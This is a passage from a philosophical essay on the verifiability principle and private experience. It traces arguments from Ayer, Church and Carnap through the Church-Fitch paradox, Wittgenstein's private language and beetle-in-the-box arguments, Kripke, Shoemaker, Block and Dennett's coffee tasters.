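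Neurath's position also has a problem, because many consistent systems of sentences are possible and he needs some way to pick out the true one. Carnap and Hempel, defending a view like his, answered that the true system is the one the scientists of our culture accept. Ayer replied in *Verification and Experience* that every rival system could contain the sentence "scientists accept this system and no other". To find out which system is right about this, we would have to observe the scientists. Neurath can explain how a community corrects its members' reports, but he can no longer explain why anyone should treat a report as evidence.

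### "I am in pain"

The principle requires that verification be possible but does not specify who must be able to carry it out. This makes no difference for a statement about the far side of the moon, because anyone who got there could look. But whether a statement about pain counts as verifiable depends almost entirely on who must be able to verify it.

If the speaker's own verification counts, "I am in pain" is meaningful, and I verify it by feeling the pain. Ayer asks how he knows that he is angry, and can think of no better answer than that he feels it. A woman with a toothache can verify "I have a toothache" in the same way. If the principle requires only that somebody could verify a sentence, then sentences about her toothache are as meaningful as sentences about the mountain on the moon, even if the toothache is an ache over and above her physical state. The verifiability objection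 then fails. A positivist could save the objection by requiring that I be able to verify whatever I say. Uebel notes that Ayer chose this version, which the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle called "verifiability-by-me". It leads back to the view that a toothache is an ache in my case and behaviour in hers.

Some claims about experience would remain unverifiable even if each person could verify his or her own experiences. Schlick imagined showing the same green paper to two people and asking whether they see the same colour. Each can attend to only one of the two experiences, so nobody can compare them. He concluded that saying the two people see the same colour means only that they react alike. A claim that someone has an experience she herself is unaware of, like the one in Cohen and Dennett's case of the isolated colour areas, would also remain unverifiable.

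Suppose that the speaker's own verification does not count. "I am in pain" is still meaningful, and often true, but it means that I am in a kind of physical state that other people can test for, and they may be able to correct me about it. If I add that it also hurts, in a sense that no public test could bear on, neither that claim nor its denial is meaningful.

Someone who takes this option needs a reason to accept the dentist's observations and reject the patient's. Other dentists can look at the same X-ray, which is a good reason to prefer X-rays when dentists have to agree, but it doesn't explain why a sentence that only the patient can verify should be meaningless. Carnap's explanation was that such a sentence would mean nothing to anyone else, because no one else could test it. If he is right, the patient cannot tell us about an ache that goes beyond her physical state. It does not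 follow that she has no such ache, or that she cannot understand her own thoughts about it.

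## Why the principle failed, and whether truths can be unverifiable, 1936 to the present

The positivists disagreed about who must be able to verify a sentence, and they also struggled to say what makes a sentence verifiable. They wanted a test that the statements of science would pass and sentences such as "the Absolute is lazy" would fail. (The Absolute was the British idealist F. H. Bradley's name for reality as a single whole.) They tried for about twenty years to formulate one, but each version either excluded part of science or allowed every sentence to pass.

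### Proof and disproof by observation

Under the strictest test, a sentence is meaningful only if observations could prove it true. Schlick had already accepted that laws such as "arsenic is poisonous" fail this test, since they cover infinitely many cases. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic*, objected that most statements about history fail it too, because evidence about the past can only make them highly probable.

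Another option is to accept a sentence only if observations could prove it false. "Arsenic is poisonous" might then pass, but "there is at least one red swan" fails, since no finite search can rule out a red swan somewhere. The lecture notes *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), which draw on the philosopher Scott Soames, consider accepting any sentence that observations could prove either true or false. This still excludes sentences that combine "every" with "some", such as "every poison has some antidote". We can't prove it true, because we can't check every poison. We can't prove it false either, because we would have to check every substance to show that none of them counteracts a particular poison.

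Ayer thought that observations never strictly disprove a hypothesis, because we always rely on assumptions about the circumstances. If someone eats a powder we believe is arsenic and feels fine, arsenic may still be poisonous, because the powder may not have been arsenic.

### Ayer's weaker tests and Church's proof

In 1936 Ayer required only that a sentence make some difference to what we can predict in order to be meaningful. An observation sentence, such as "this is white", records an actual or possible observation. On Ayer's test, a sentence is meaningful if we can combine it with other premises and deduce an observation sentence that does not follow from the other premises alone.

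Ayer put no limit on the other premises, and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin showed that the test therefore admits everything. To "the Absolute is lazy", add the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white". Together they imply that this is white, and the added premise does not imply it alone. The same trick works for any sentence. In the introduction to his 1946 edition, Ayer conceded that the test was "far too liberal" and replaced it with two definitions:

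- A sentence is directly verifiable if it is an observation sentence, or if it combines with observation sentences to imply a further observation sentence that they do not imply alone.
- A sentence is indirectly verifiable if it combines with other premises to imply a directly verifiable sentence that they do not imply alone. Each of these premises must be analytic (true because of what its words mean), directly verifiable, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable.

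A meaningful statement of fact now had to satisfy one of the definitions. This was meant to stop people from using premises like Berlin's.

The American logician Alonzo Church found a way round the repair, which he published in a two-page review (Church (1949), *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*). His proof, as *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* presents it, needs three observation sentences, none of which implies another. For example:

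- p: the tooth is black;
- q: the cheek is swollen;
- r: the patient winces.

Let S be any sentence whatever, and build a compound sentence X: "either (not p, and q) or (r, and not S)".

1. X is directly verifiable. If we add p to X, we rule out the first half of X, so the second half must hold, and r follows. But r does not follow from p alone.
2. X and S together imply q, because S rules out the second half of X, and the first half contains q.
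3. Suppose that X alone does not imply q. Then S combines with a directly verifiable premise, X, to imply an observation sentence that X does not imply alone. So S is indirectly verifiable.
4. Suppose instead that X alone does imply q. Then each half of X must imply q, so r and not-S together imply q. Since r alone does not imply q, not-S is directly verifiable.

So for any sentence, either it or its denial passes the test. If S is "the Absolute is lazy", line 3 applies, because a wince and an energetic Absolute do not imply a swollen cheek. Line 4 would not help Ayer, because he could hardly call a sentence nonsense while accepting its denial as meaningful. S could equally be "her toothache hurts in a way that no test could detect", so a positivist cannot use the repaired test to reject that sentence either.

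Hempel raised a simpler problem. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" implies "this is red", so it passes the test. Suppose the thing is red and every meaningful sentence is true or false. If the whole sentence is true, the Absolute is lazy. If it is false, then since the thing is red, it must be false that the Absolute is lazy. Either way, "the Absolute is lazy" has a truth value, which nonsense cannot have. A positivist can reply that a sentence with a nonsensical part is itself nonsense, but then needs a separate test for the parts. Carnap later worked on a test for individual terms.

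### Carnap's retreat from assertion to proposal

The principle also seems to be meaningless by its own standard, because it does not look true by definition and no observation seems to bear on it. Ayer answered that the principle defines one sense of "meaning", the sense in which people understand scientific and everyday statements. He admitted that a metaphysician was unlikely to accept the definition, and that getting rid of metaphysics would require analyzing particular arguments in detail.

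Carnap had a better answer. He treated the principle as a proposal about how to build a language for science, which can be useful or useless but not true or false. Carnap (1937), in *Testability and Meaning--Continued*, illustrates the change with the sentence "This stone is now thinking about Vienna". The Circle used to call this sentence meaningless, but Carnap now preferred a language in which it is meaningful and false. He said the Circle's mistake had been to present a decision about language as though it were a discovery.

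He also offered a choice of requirements. In *Testability and Meaning*, a sentence is confirmable if we know what observations would support it, and testable if we also know a procedure for getting that evidence, such as an experiment. Either requirement can be "complete", which roughly means that a sentence must be as open to checking as a simple statement about an observable thing, a standard that laws never meet.

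| Requirement | Admits laws of nature | Admits properties that we could recognise but have no method of testing for |
|---|---|---|
| Complete testability | No | No |
| Complete confirmability | No | Yes |
| Testability | Yes | No |
| Confirmability | Yes | Yes |

Carnap thought confirmability, the weakest of the four requirements, was enough for an empiricist and still kept out metaphysics, but it does not obviously keep out private experience. He counts "having a feeling of anger" as observable because an angry person can normally confirm directly that he is angry. He also allows a language of reports like "now anger", though he says it is suitable only for talking to oneself. In a shared language, anger has to be a state of a person who can be found at a particular place and time.

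Hilary Putnam objected that Carnap's argument was circular. Carnap tolerates different languages because he thinks there is no fact about which one is correct, and according to Putnam, he could defend that view only by relying on the verifiability principle. Uebel, following Thomas Ricketts, replies that Carnap does not have to prove this view. Carnap only has to show that a restricted language serves the purposes of science, and he can ask anyone who talks about the "correct" language to explain what that means. This answers Putnam, but it makes the principle much less of a threat to the claim that a toothache hurts over and above its functions. Someone who makes that claim can decline Carnap's proposal, and nothing in it shows that the claim is nonsense.

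### Hempel, Quine and what survives

In papers from 1950 and 1951, Hempel reviewed the attempts to find a test. According to Uebel, Hempel concluded that empirical content belongs to whole theories or large parts of them, and that there was very little prospect of stating a test even for those.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued for a similar view, now called holism, in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He held that observations confirm or disconfirm most sentences only as parts of a larger theory. For example, "her tooth is decayed" predicts a dark patch on an X-ray only if the machine works and the dentist is right about how X-rays pass through teeth. If there is no patch, the dentist could give up any of these beliefs. Ayer had already used a similar point to argue that observations cannot conclusively disprove a hypothesis, and Carnap had cited the French physicist Pierre Duhem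 for it in 1934.

Holism makes it hard to identify a sentence that contributes nothing to a theory's predictions. If we add "the Absolute is lazy" to physics, the enlarged theory still makes all the right predictions, and a test that applies only to whole theories cannot single out the added sentence. But Quine still thought observation was relevant to meaning, and he readily said that he held a verification theory of meaning himself.

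Uebel defends a modest version of Carnap's test for factual content, which applies only to languages philosophers construct for science. Since the designer of such a language can write scientific laws into its rules, the test can assess a sentence together with the theory it belongs to, as Quine's argument requires. Uebel points to recent work on Carnap's later criteria and argues that the search for a precise test is unfinished and could still succeed.

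If he is right, scientists may have a good reason to keep some sentences out of their theories. This restriction resembles the mildest version of the verifiability objection, the rule about evidence, which leaves open whether private pain exists.

### If every truth is knowable

A critic can drop the test of meaning and claim that every truth must be knowable by somebody. There is a short proof against this claim too, and it also goes back to Church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) explains that the logician Frederic Fitch published the proof in 1963, after learning of it from an anonymous referee in 1945. Scholars identified the referee as Church only in 2005.

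Suppose that Carnap sneezed an even number of times in 1928, and that nobody ever knows this. Let p be "Carnap sneezed an even number of times in 1928", and let Kp mean that somebody, at some time, knows that p. The proof then runs as follows:

1. p, and not Kp. This is the supposition.
2. If every truth is knowable, somebody could know the truth in line 1. So K(p and not Kp) is possible.
3. Suppose somebody did know it. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. So this person would know p, and would also know that not Kp.
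4. People can know only what is true. So if somebody knows that not Kp, then not Kp.
5. By line 3, Kp, and by line 4, not Kp. This is a contradiction, so nobody knows "p and not Kp".
6. Lines 3 to 5 used only logic and two general principles about knowledge, so they hold in any possible situation. It is therefore impossible for anyone to know "p and not Kp".
7. Line 6 contradicts line 2. So if every truth is knowable, line 1 must be false, and the same goes for any other choice of p.
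8. So if every truth is knowable, then whenever p is true, somebody at some time knows that p.

The result is that if every truth can be known, then every truth is known. In symbols, ∀p(p → ◇Kp) implies ∀p(p → Kp), where ◇ means "it is possible that" and Kp means "someone knows that p". Almost everyone will reject the conclusion that every truth is known, since nobody knows, for example, how many sneezes there have been. They must therefore accept that some truths are unknowable.

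A friend could have counted the sneezes, so their number was knowable. But nobody could know the combined truth that the number was even *and that nobody ever knows it*, because if the friend had counted, the second part would have been false.

The proof does not obviously threaten Carnap's weaker requirement. If a coin weighted towards heads falls into the sea, I have some evidence that it landed heads and that nobody will ever know it did. But a requirement only slightly weaker than knowledge may not help, because similar paradoxes arise for rational belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

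### Dummett's anti-realism

Uebel describes an early objection that the philosopher Margaret MacDonald made to Schlick's account of meaning. She said that she must understand a statement before she can tell which experiences would verify it. Schlick agreed that understanding comes before checking, and said that understanding a statement means knowing what would count as checking it.

The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett later argued for a view of this kind. He held that understanding a sentence is a form of knowledge, and that speakers must be able to show this knowledge in how they use the sentence. Otherwise nobody could learn the language from them, or tell whether two speakers meant the same thing. I can show that I understand "it is raining" by saying it when it rains. But if understanding a sentence meant knowing what would make it true even in cases where nobody could ever detect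 this, I could not show that I had this knowledge in those cases, because I cannot respond to something I cannot detect. Dummett concluded that understanding a sentence is knowing what would justify asserting it, and that truth cannot go beyond what we could in principle recognise.

Dummett's example was "Jones was brave", said of a dead man who never faced danger. If nothing anyone could have found out would settle the matter, Dummett saw no reason to insist that Jones must have been either brave or not brave.

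A realist can reply that speakers show they understand a sentence by showing they understand its parts. I can count sneezes, tell even numbers from odd ones and use a calendar, so I understand the sentence about Carnap even though nobody can check it. Dummett would answer that this shows only that I know how to count when counting is possible. The realist's reply is less convincing for another person's pain, because critics will say that I learned to apply "pain" to other people only by watching what they do.

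Dummett's view seems to imply that every truth is knowable, so its defenders need a way to escape the Church-Fitch proof. One way is to adopt intuitionistic logic, which comes from the view that mathematical truth depends on our being able to construct proofs. This logic does not let us infer p from "not not p", so, as Timothy Williamson pointed out, line 8 weakens to "if p, then not not Kp". An anti-realist can then say that not all truths are known, while denying that there is a truth nobody knows. However, the weakened line implies that if nobody ever knows that the number of sneezes was even, then it was not even. Likewise, if nobody ever knows that it was not even, then it is false that it was not even. These two conclusions contradict each other, so the anti-realist has to deny that there is any question whose answer nobody ever knows.

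Dorothy Edgington changes the principle instead. She requires only that if something is true in our actual situation, someone in a possible situation knows that it is true in ours. So someone in a different 1928 could know that in our 1928 the number of sneezes was even and nobody counted them. Williamson objects that it is hard to see how this person could have a thought about our situation in particular. Nothing causally connects her to our situation, and if she used the word "actually", she would refer to her own.

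Neil Tennant restricts the principle to statements that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes "p, and nobody ever knows that p". Williamson tried to revive the paradox against this version. Suppose a fragment of Roman pottery lies at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it, and let n be the number of books now on my desk. The statement "there is pottery there, and if anyone ever knows that there is, n is even" is true, because nobody ever knows about the pottery. If someone could know this statement, that person would know about the pottery, so n would have to be even. The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" shows that n is odd, so n would be both even and odd. Tennant answers that one of the two statements always fails his restriction. If there are 13 books, knowing the first statement would require 13 to be even, which is a contradiction.

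Dummett himself restricted the principle to simple statements and defined the truth of complex ones in terms of simple ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about whether the proof goes wrong and, if so, where.

Tennant has a good reply to critics who call his restriction ad hoc. The Church-Fitch proof shows that some truths are unknowable because of their logical form, whereas realists and anti-realists were arguing about whether a truth could be unknowable because of its subject matter. There is no contradiction in someone knowing that another person has an ache in the realist's sense, so the proof does not show that facts about experience are unknowable. A defender of the verifiability objection can accept the proof, adopt Tennant's principle, and still hold that there are no experiences that nobody could know about. To use this against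 ordinary aches, they would also have to show that the person with the ache does not know about it.

### Lost events and distant photons

Most people believe in some facts that nobody can now check. In 1936 Ayer treated statements about the past as rules for predicting the experiences we would normally say verify them, but he withdrew this view in 1946. He then argued that when a person lives is a contingent fact, just as where he is at a given moment is, so a past event is observable in principle even if it has left no traces.

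*The Fabric of Real Things*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a stranger example. Suppose someone says that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. We could never find any trace of this, but the claim is meaningful, and we are right to think it false.

Carnap discussed the claim that the stars would keep to their courses if every living thing disappeared. Nobody could be there to check. But astronomers have tested the laws of celestial mechanics many times, and those laws do not depend on whether anyone is alive. The evidence for the laws is therefore evidence for the claim.

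Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, applies similar reasoning to a photon sent towards an empty region between superclusters of galaxies. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be too far away to ever affect the sender again, but physics implies that it keeps going. Yudkowsky rejects zombies, imagined physical duplicates of people that behave identically but have no experience. He uses the photon to warn readers who agree with him not to reject zombies on the grounds that whatever we can't see doesn't exist, because that rule is "just not Bayesian".

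Bayesian reasoners give each hypothesis a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Let L be the known laws of physics, and let L* be the same laws with one exception, that photons vanish once they can no longer affect us. Let E be all the observations we will ever make. L and L* predict E equally well, so by Bayes's theorem:

P(L | E) / P(L* | E) = P(L) / P(L*)

The evidence cannot change the odds between the two hypotheses. If we favour L, it must be because L was more plausible from the start, and the reason usually given is that L is simpler. L* adds an exception that explains nothing and depends on where we happen to be. Someone who saw no reason to prefer simpler laws would have no reason to believe in the photon.

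The choice can have practical consequences. If colonists were about to leave on a spaceship that would pass beyond the same horizon, we would care whether they went on living afterwards. They could confirm that they had, although nobody on Earth could. Similarly, the person with the burnt hand can apparently confirm a pain that nobody else can check.

The known laws of physics imply that the ship goes on existing. If pain is a function, physical facts and laws also settle whether another person is in pain. But if pain is something further, as many phenomenal realists think, we need an additional law connecting brain states with experience, and my only direct evidence for such a law comes from my own case. Once I accept that evidence, simplicity supports Mill's inference. "Brains in this state come with pain" is a simpler law than "brains in this state come with pain only if they are mine",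 which, like L*, makes an exception that depends on me.

But a critic can also appeal to simplicity. A theory without pain of this further kind is simpler, and it may predict everything that other people can observe, including my saying "that burns". The critic's theory has the advantage if E contains only public observations, but it is false if E includes the fact that I am in pain in the realist's sense. The photon example cannot settle which evidence to include, and phenomenal realists need the certainty argument, or something like it, to justify including their own pain.

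Even if they succeed, it is much harder to justify belief in an experience that the subject denies having, such as the one that might occur in Cohen and Dennett's patient with the isolated colour areas. Under one possible law, activity in those areas is enough for an experience of colour, while under another, the areas must also be connected to the parts of the brain that produce reports. Both laws fit every experience that anyone has reported. The second also deserves to be taken more seriously than L*, because experience might really depend on those connections.

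## Arguments that an undetectable difference is no difference, 1953 to 1992

By the 1950s few philosophers still hoped for a general test that would separate meaningful sentences from nonsense. Some philosophers still argued that experiences cannot differ in a way that nobody could detect, but tried to do so without the verifiability principle. Ludwig Wittgenstein started from what it takes for a word to have a meaning, and Sydney Shoemaker from the fact that we know about our own experience. Daniel Dennett used cases in which even the subject cannot tell what they experienced.

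### The diary

Wittgenstein asks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) whether a person could have a language for sensations that nobody else could understand. Its words would refer to things that only the speaker can know, so nobody else could ever work out what they mean. A secret code would not count, because other people could decipher it. Law points out in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* that Samuel Pepys wrote parts of his diary in a private code, and other people eventually read it.

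Hardly any philosopher has claimed to speak a private language, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* argues that many have relied on the possibility of one. When Descartes doubts everything outside his mind, he still has to pick out his own experiences without help from the public world. Russell said in his 1918 lectures that the vocabulary of a logically perfect language would be largely private to each speaker.

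The word "pain" does not belong to a private language. On Wittgenstein's account, a child who hurts himself cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences to use in place of crying. He therefore imagines a sensation that has no outward signs. I decide to keep a diary of it and write "S" in a calendar on every day that I have it. His argument that "S" means nothing, even to me, goes roughly like this:

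1. I cannot explain "S" in words that other people understand, or it would not be private. I can only concentrate on the sensation while I write the sign.
2. Doing this gives "S" a meaning only if it settles which later uses of "S" would be correct.
3. Concentrating does not settle that. Later sensations will resemble this one in some ways and not in others, and I have done nothing to fix which ways matter.
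4. So when I write "S" again, I have no standard except that it seems right. But if whatever seems right is right, then "here we can't talk about 'right'".
5. So "S" is not a word, even for me.

The argument depends mostly on line 3, which Wittgenstein only hints at when he says that naming something requires a lot of "stage-setting" in the language. If I point at a table and say "tove", I may mean the table, its colour or the number one, and you can tell which only if you know what kind of word I am introducing. Attending to a sensation is ambiguous in the same way, and a private speaker has no other words to resolve the ambiguity.

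The Stanford Encyclopedia considers what "S" might mean when I write it the second time. If it means "the kind of sensation I am having now", "this is S" could not be false, so it tells me nothing. If it means the kind of sensation I named last week, I must have succeeded in naming a kind then, which is the point in question. The first case directly challenges Schlick's claim that statements such as "here now pain" are certain.

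Many early critics took the argument to rest on doubts about memory. They objected that public language depends on memory too, so the argument would rule out all language. If I check my memory of a train's departure time against the printed timetable, I still have to trust that I am reading the timetable correctly. Wittgenstein encouraged this reading by comparing a person who checks one memory against another to someone who buys several copies of a newspaper to check that it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, his concern is that "S" in the diary case may never have had a meaning to remember, rather than that I might forget its meaning. A bad memory of a timetable is still a memory of something that existed.

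Wittgenstein then gives "S" a use by imagining that he discovers his blood pressure rises whenever he writes it, so that he can report the rise without an instrument. "S" is now useful, but other people can understand it. He adds that it no longer matters whether he has recognised the sensation correctly, because his reports about his blood pressure would be just as good even if he got it wrong every time. He says something similar about a man who keeps forgetting which sensation "pain" stands for, yet always uses the word as everyone else does. He compares this to a wheel that turns without moving anything else, which "is not part of the mechanism".

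A phenomenal realist can accept that the meaning of "pain" does not depend on whether the man's sensations really change from one day to the next. It does not follow that there is no fact about whether they change.

### The beetle in the box

Wittgenstein's best-known example is about people who say they know what pain is only from their own case. Suppose everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. Each person says he knows what a beetle is only by looking at his own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. If the word "beetle" still has a use in these people's language, it isn't used to name the thing in the box, which "cancels out, whatever it is".

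Wittgenstein's conclusion is conditional. If we think of "pain" as the name of a private object, then the object drops out as irrelevant. He rejects that way of thinking about the word, not pain itself, though people often read him as denying that there is anything in the box. When an imaginary critic asks him to admit that pain-behaviour with pain differs from pain-behaviour without it, he answers, "What greater difference could there be?" When the critic accuses him of treating the sensation as nothing, he says that it is "not a *something*, but not a *nothing* either". He also denies that "pain" means crying. It is hard to say exactly what his positive view is, and he may not have wanted one.

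Wittgenstein does object to how philosophers state the certainty argument. He claims that nobody can say "I know I am in pain", except as a joke or as a longer way of saying "I am in pain". We talk about knowledge where someone could find out, doubt or be mistaken, and he thinks none of this applies to my own pain. Someone who insists on his private knowledge is like a man who says "But I know how tall I am!" and puts his hand on top of his head. If Wittgenstein is right, the first line of the certainty argument is badly put, but its defender could drop the word "know" and argue from "I am in pain" that any theory on which nobody is ever in pain is false.

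The harder question is whether "I am in pain" describes anything that a theory of functions leaves out. The beetle suggests that it does not, at least if what is left out could vary or vanish without affecting how anyone uses the word. But the example makes the boxes look emptier than they are, because each owner can look into his own and, in the case of pain, reacts to what he finds there. *The Private Language Argument* (Coelho, 2009) summarises the criticisms of C. W. K. Mundle, who accepted that I may be unable to say whether your pain is like mine, but thought that your behaviour and descriptions leave little doubt that you sometimes have one. This is Mill's inference again. Wittgenstein asks how anyone can generalise "so irresponsibly" from one case, but he does not argue there that the inference is bad.

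L. C. Holborow, answering Mundle, proposed a compromise. He thought Wittgenstein had ruled out words for sensations that are private in every respect, but not a partly private language. For example, I might use the public word "ache" but privately distinguish two striking kinds of ache that I can't describe to anyone. Coelho objects that this private distinction would need a standard of correctness just as much as "S" does. Holborow's proposal at least seems closer to ordinary life than the diary, since people often feel they recognise a sensation they have no word for.

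### Does the argument need the verifiability principle?

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1964 that the private language argument was the verifiability principle over again. Her target was the version that Norman Malcolm had published in a review of Wittgenstein's book ten years earlier. *Wittgenstein on Representation, Privileged Objects, and Private Languages* (1983) reports her analysis of it in three steps:

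1. A word for a kind of thing must have a rule for its use.
2. If there is a rule, then following it must differ from seeming to follow it.
3. If there is such a difference, it must be possible to find out whether someone has really followed the rule.

Only the last step excludes "S", and Thomson saw no reason to accept that step unless one already believes that a difference nobody can discover is no difference. Without that step, I might use "S" correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, although no one, including me, could ever tell.

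The 1983 paper grants that Malcolm may have relied on the principle but says that he didn't need to, because the argument requires only some way to distinguish following a rule from seeming to follow it. It adds that requiring distinctions to make a difference may be a sort of verificationism, but hardly the positivists' sort. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's similar reading, the trouble with "S" is that nothing I did created a rule, so there is nothing to find out.

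This is a better argument than the one Thomson attacked, but it moves the dispute to line 3 of the diary argument. A realist may say that some sensations simply are alike, as two itches are and an itch and a burn are not, and that when I concentrate on an itch I name its kind. Tuesday's sensation would then either be of that kind or not, whether or not anyone could check. Wittgenstein would reply that being alike does not make sensations members of a kind until someone has a practice of sorting them. Neither side can settle this by appealing to verification.

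Saul Kripke found a different argument in Wittgenstein, which he published in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). It applies to every word, and his main example is "plus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains it as follows. Suppose that I have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks me for 68 + 57. I answer "125". A sceptic says that, given what I meant by "plus" in the past, I should have answered "5", because I meant a function called "quus":

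x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic knows that this is absurd, but if he is wrong, some fact about me must make it true that I meant plus. My past answers can't be that fact, because they fit both functions. A general instruction I once gave myself, such as "always count the two heaps together", can't be that fact either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. My disposition to say "125" determines what I will say, but the question is what I *ought* to say to keep to what I meant, and I am also disposed to make mistakes.

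Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, explains why the argument of Kripke's sceptic is not verificationist. The sceptic lets me remember everything I have ever done, thought and felt. If there were a fact about what I meant, it would have to be somewhere in that record, yet I still cannot justify any claim about what I meant. The sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. A verificationist would conclude this merely because the fact could not be detected, whereas the sceptic has looked everywhere he thinks it could be. His argument therefore depends on the assumption that the record covers every place such a fact could be found. A critic can answer that meaning something is a fact of its own kind, which nobody should expect to find among past actions, images and feelings.

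Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that there is no such fact and instead explains talk about meaning by agreement. We may say that someone means plus by "plus" when her answers agree with ours in enough cases. A community can apply this test to "plus" or "green" but not to "S", because nobody else uses "S" and nobody could tell whether she was using it as they would. That is why Kripke thinks a private language is impossible. Wright doubts that this solution is coherent. It also faces a difficulty as an account of Wittgenstein, who says immediately after stating the paradox that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding.

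Kripke's sceptic searches a record that includes experiences and finds only that they do not fix what words mean, so the argument does not show that experiences are unreal. If the argument succeeds, "experience" gets its meaning from public use, and a realist then has to explain how a public word can stand for something that no public use depends on. In a 1969 book that the 1983 paper cites, David Pears suggested that Wittgenstein had shown only that the *meaning* of a sensation word cannot be private, and that its *reference*, the thing it stands for, still could be. Wittgenstein had considered this reply and thought that replacing "means" with "refers to" did not help. Pears's distinction would at least allow two people to use "red" in the same way while their experiences of red differed.

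### Shoemaker's argument from self-knowledge

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker made no claims about private words. In *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975), he defended functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role. Critics had objected that a system might have states with all the causes and effects of pain and yet feel nothing. Philosophers call this the possibility of "absent qualia". Shoemaker's argument against it uses the very premise that phenomenal realists start from, that we know we have experiences:

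1. Suppose there could be a state with all the causes and effects of pain that nobody feels. Call it imitation pain. Since real pain makes people believe that they feel something, imitation pain does so too.
2. Then whether a state is felt makes no difference to what its subject believes about it.
3. I can know by introspection that I feel something only if my belief depends on my feeling it.
4. So nobody could know by introspection that he or she feels pain, and other people could not learn it from behaviour either.
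5. But we do know that we feel pain.
6. So imitation pain is impossible.

Like the verifiability objection, this argument concludes that there is no undetectable absence of experience. But the positivists would have called the hypothesis of imitation pain meaningless, whereas Shoemaker thought it was false and gave a reason. He also accepted that some undetectable differences are possible, since two people who react alike might experience colours differently, as with Schlick's green paper, as long as both experience something.

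Ned Block replied in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?* (1980) that line 2 does not follow from line 1. A battery and a wound spring can drive the hands of two clocks in the same way, but it does not follow that the spring makes no difference in the clock that has one. Similarly, another mechanism might produce in some other creature the beliefs that felt pain produces in me. My belief still depends on my pain, and line 3 gives no reason to deny that I know about it.

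Shoemaker could answer that the imitation would fool its owner completely. Block's reply still protects our knowledge of experience. Most philosophers think I can know that there is a table in front of me even though Descartes's deceiver could have given me the same belief without the table. But the reply puts the infallible version of the certainty argument at risk. If a creature with imitation pain wrongly believes that it feels pain, then the belief "I feel pain" can be false. If all of its supposed experiences are imitations, then "I have experiences" can be false too.

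Block's reply also depends on the imitation working differently inside, so it helps much less with a zombie, whose brain works exactly as mine does. If the zombie's brain is enough to make it say "that burns", mine should be enough to make me say it, and the feeling seems to play no part in causing the words. Some dualists, called epiphenomenalists, accept this. They hold that brain events cause experiences but that experiences have no physical effects. Shoemaker's argument seems to count directly against their view.

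Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, defends epiphenomenalism by rejecting the assumption that my zombie twin shares my beliefs. She compares thinking about an itch to humming a song while wondering what it is called. Because I don't know the song's name, the tune takes its place in my thought. On her view, when I think "itchiness feels like *this*", the itch is part of the thought. My twin makes the same sounds but has no itch, and so doesn't have the same thought.

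Robert Kirk had devised an example to show that this is not enough. Suppose that the processes in my brain also produce electrical patterns that mirror them exactly and affect nothing. I would know nothing about these patterns. Kirk asks how I can know about my experiences if they also affect nothing. Yetter-Chappell answers that the experiences are part of me and the electrical patterns are not. This is consistent, but it requires a person to be more than a physical thing. A critic who thinks I am a living body will say that it assumes what it needs to prove, and will point out that the twin insists on her experiences just as firmly as I do. Philosophers later built debunking arguments against experience on this observation.

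### Two coffee tasters

Block's and Yetter-Chappell's replies both assume that people can tell what their own experiences are like. Dennett (1988) tries to undermine that assumption in *Quining Qualia*. He says philosophers have traditionally taken qualia, such as the taste of coffee, to be impossible to put into words, intrinsic (independent of how they relate to anything else), private, and directly known to the person who has them. He grants that conscious experience is real and has properties, but denies that any of those properties are special in these ways.

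His main example is Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, who taste coffee for Maxwell House. Both loved the coffee when they joined the company about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says he still thinks the old taste is the best, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds, and the coffee no longer tastes that way to him.

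Either man could be wrong. Consider two hypotheses about Chase:

- His experience of the coffee has stayed the same, and his standards have changed.
- His experience has changed too slowly for him to notice, and his standards have stayed the same.

Mixtures of the two are also possible. To choose between them, Chase has to compare today's taste with the taste of six years ago, which he has only in memory. If his memory had drifted along with his experience, everything would seem to him just as it does now. Sanborn has the opposite problem, because nostalgia may have distorted his memory of the old coffee, much as people remember the desks in a childhood classroom as bigger than they were.

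Scientists could help in extreme cases. If Chase can't recognise the same coffee in a blind test a few minutes later, we should not trust him about six years. If physiologists found damage in the early part of Sanborn's taste system, that would support his story. But Dennett argues that their tests would eventually run out too, and he makes the point with another imaginary case. Surgeons cross Chase's taste connections, so that sugar tastes salty to him. Over time he adapts, and in the end he says and does everything he did before the operation. Suppose that physiologists discover that he adapted through a change in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Dennett says that this still leaves two possible stories:

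- Sugar still tastes salty to Chase, but his memories have changed to match, so he notices nothing odd.
- The comparison takes place before the experience and corrects it, so sugar tastes sweet to him again.

The physiologists know everything about the mechanism, but they cannot say at which point in it the experience occurs. Chase cannot tell them, because he would say the same thing in either case. Dennett calls an earlier version of this result an intensification of the "verificationist" argument against qualia. The positivists had worried that I cannot compare my experience with yours, and if Dennett is right, I cannot always compare my present experience with my past experience either.

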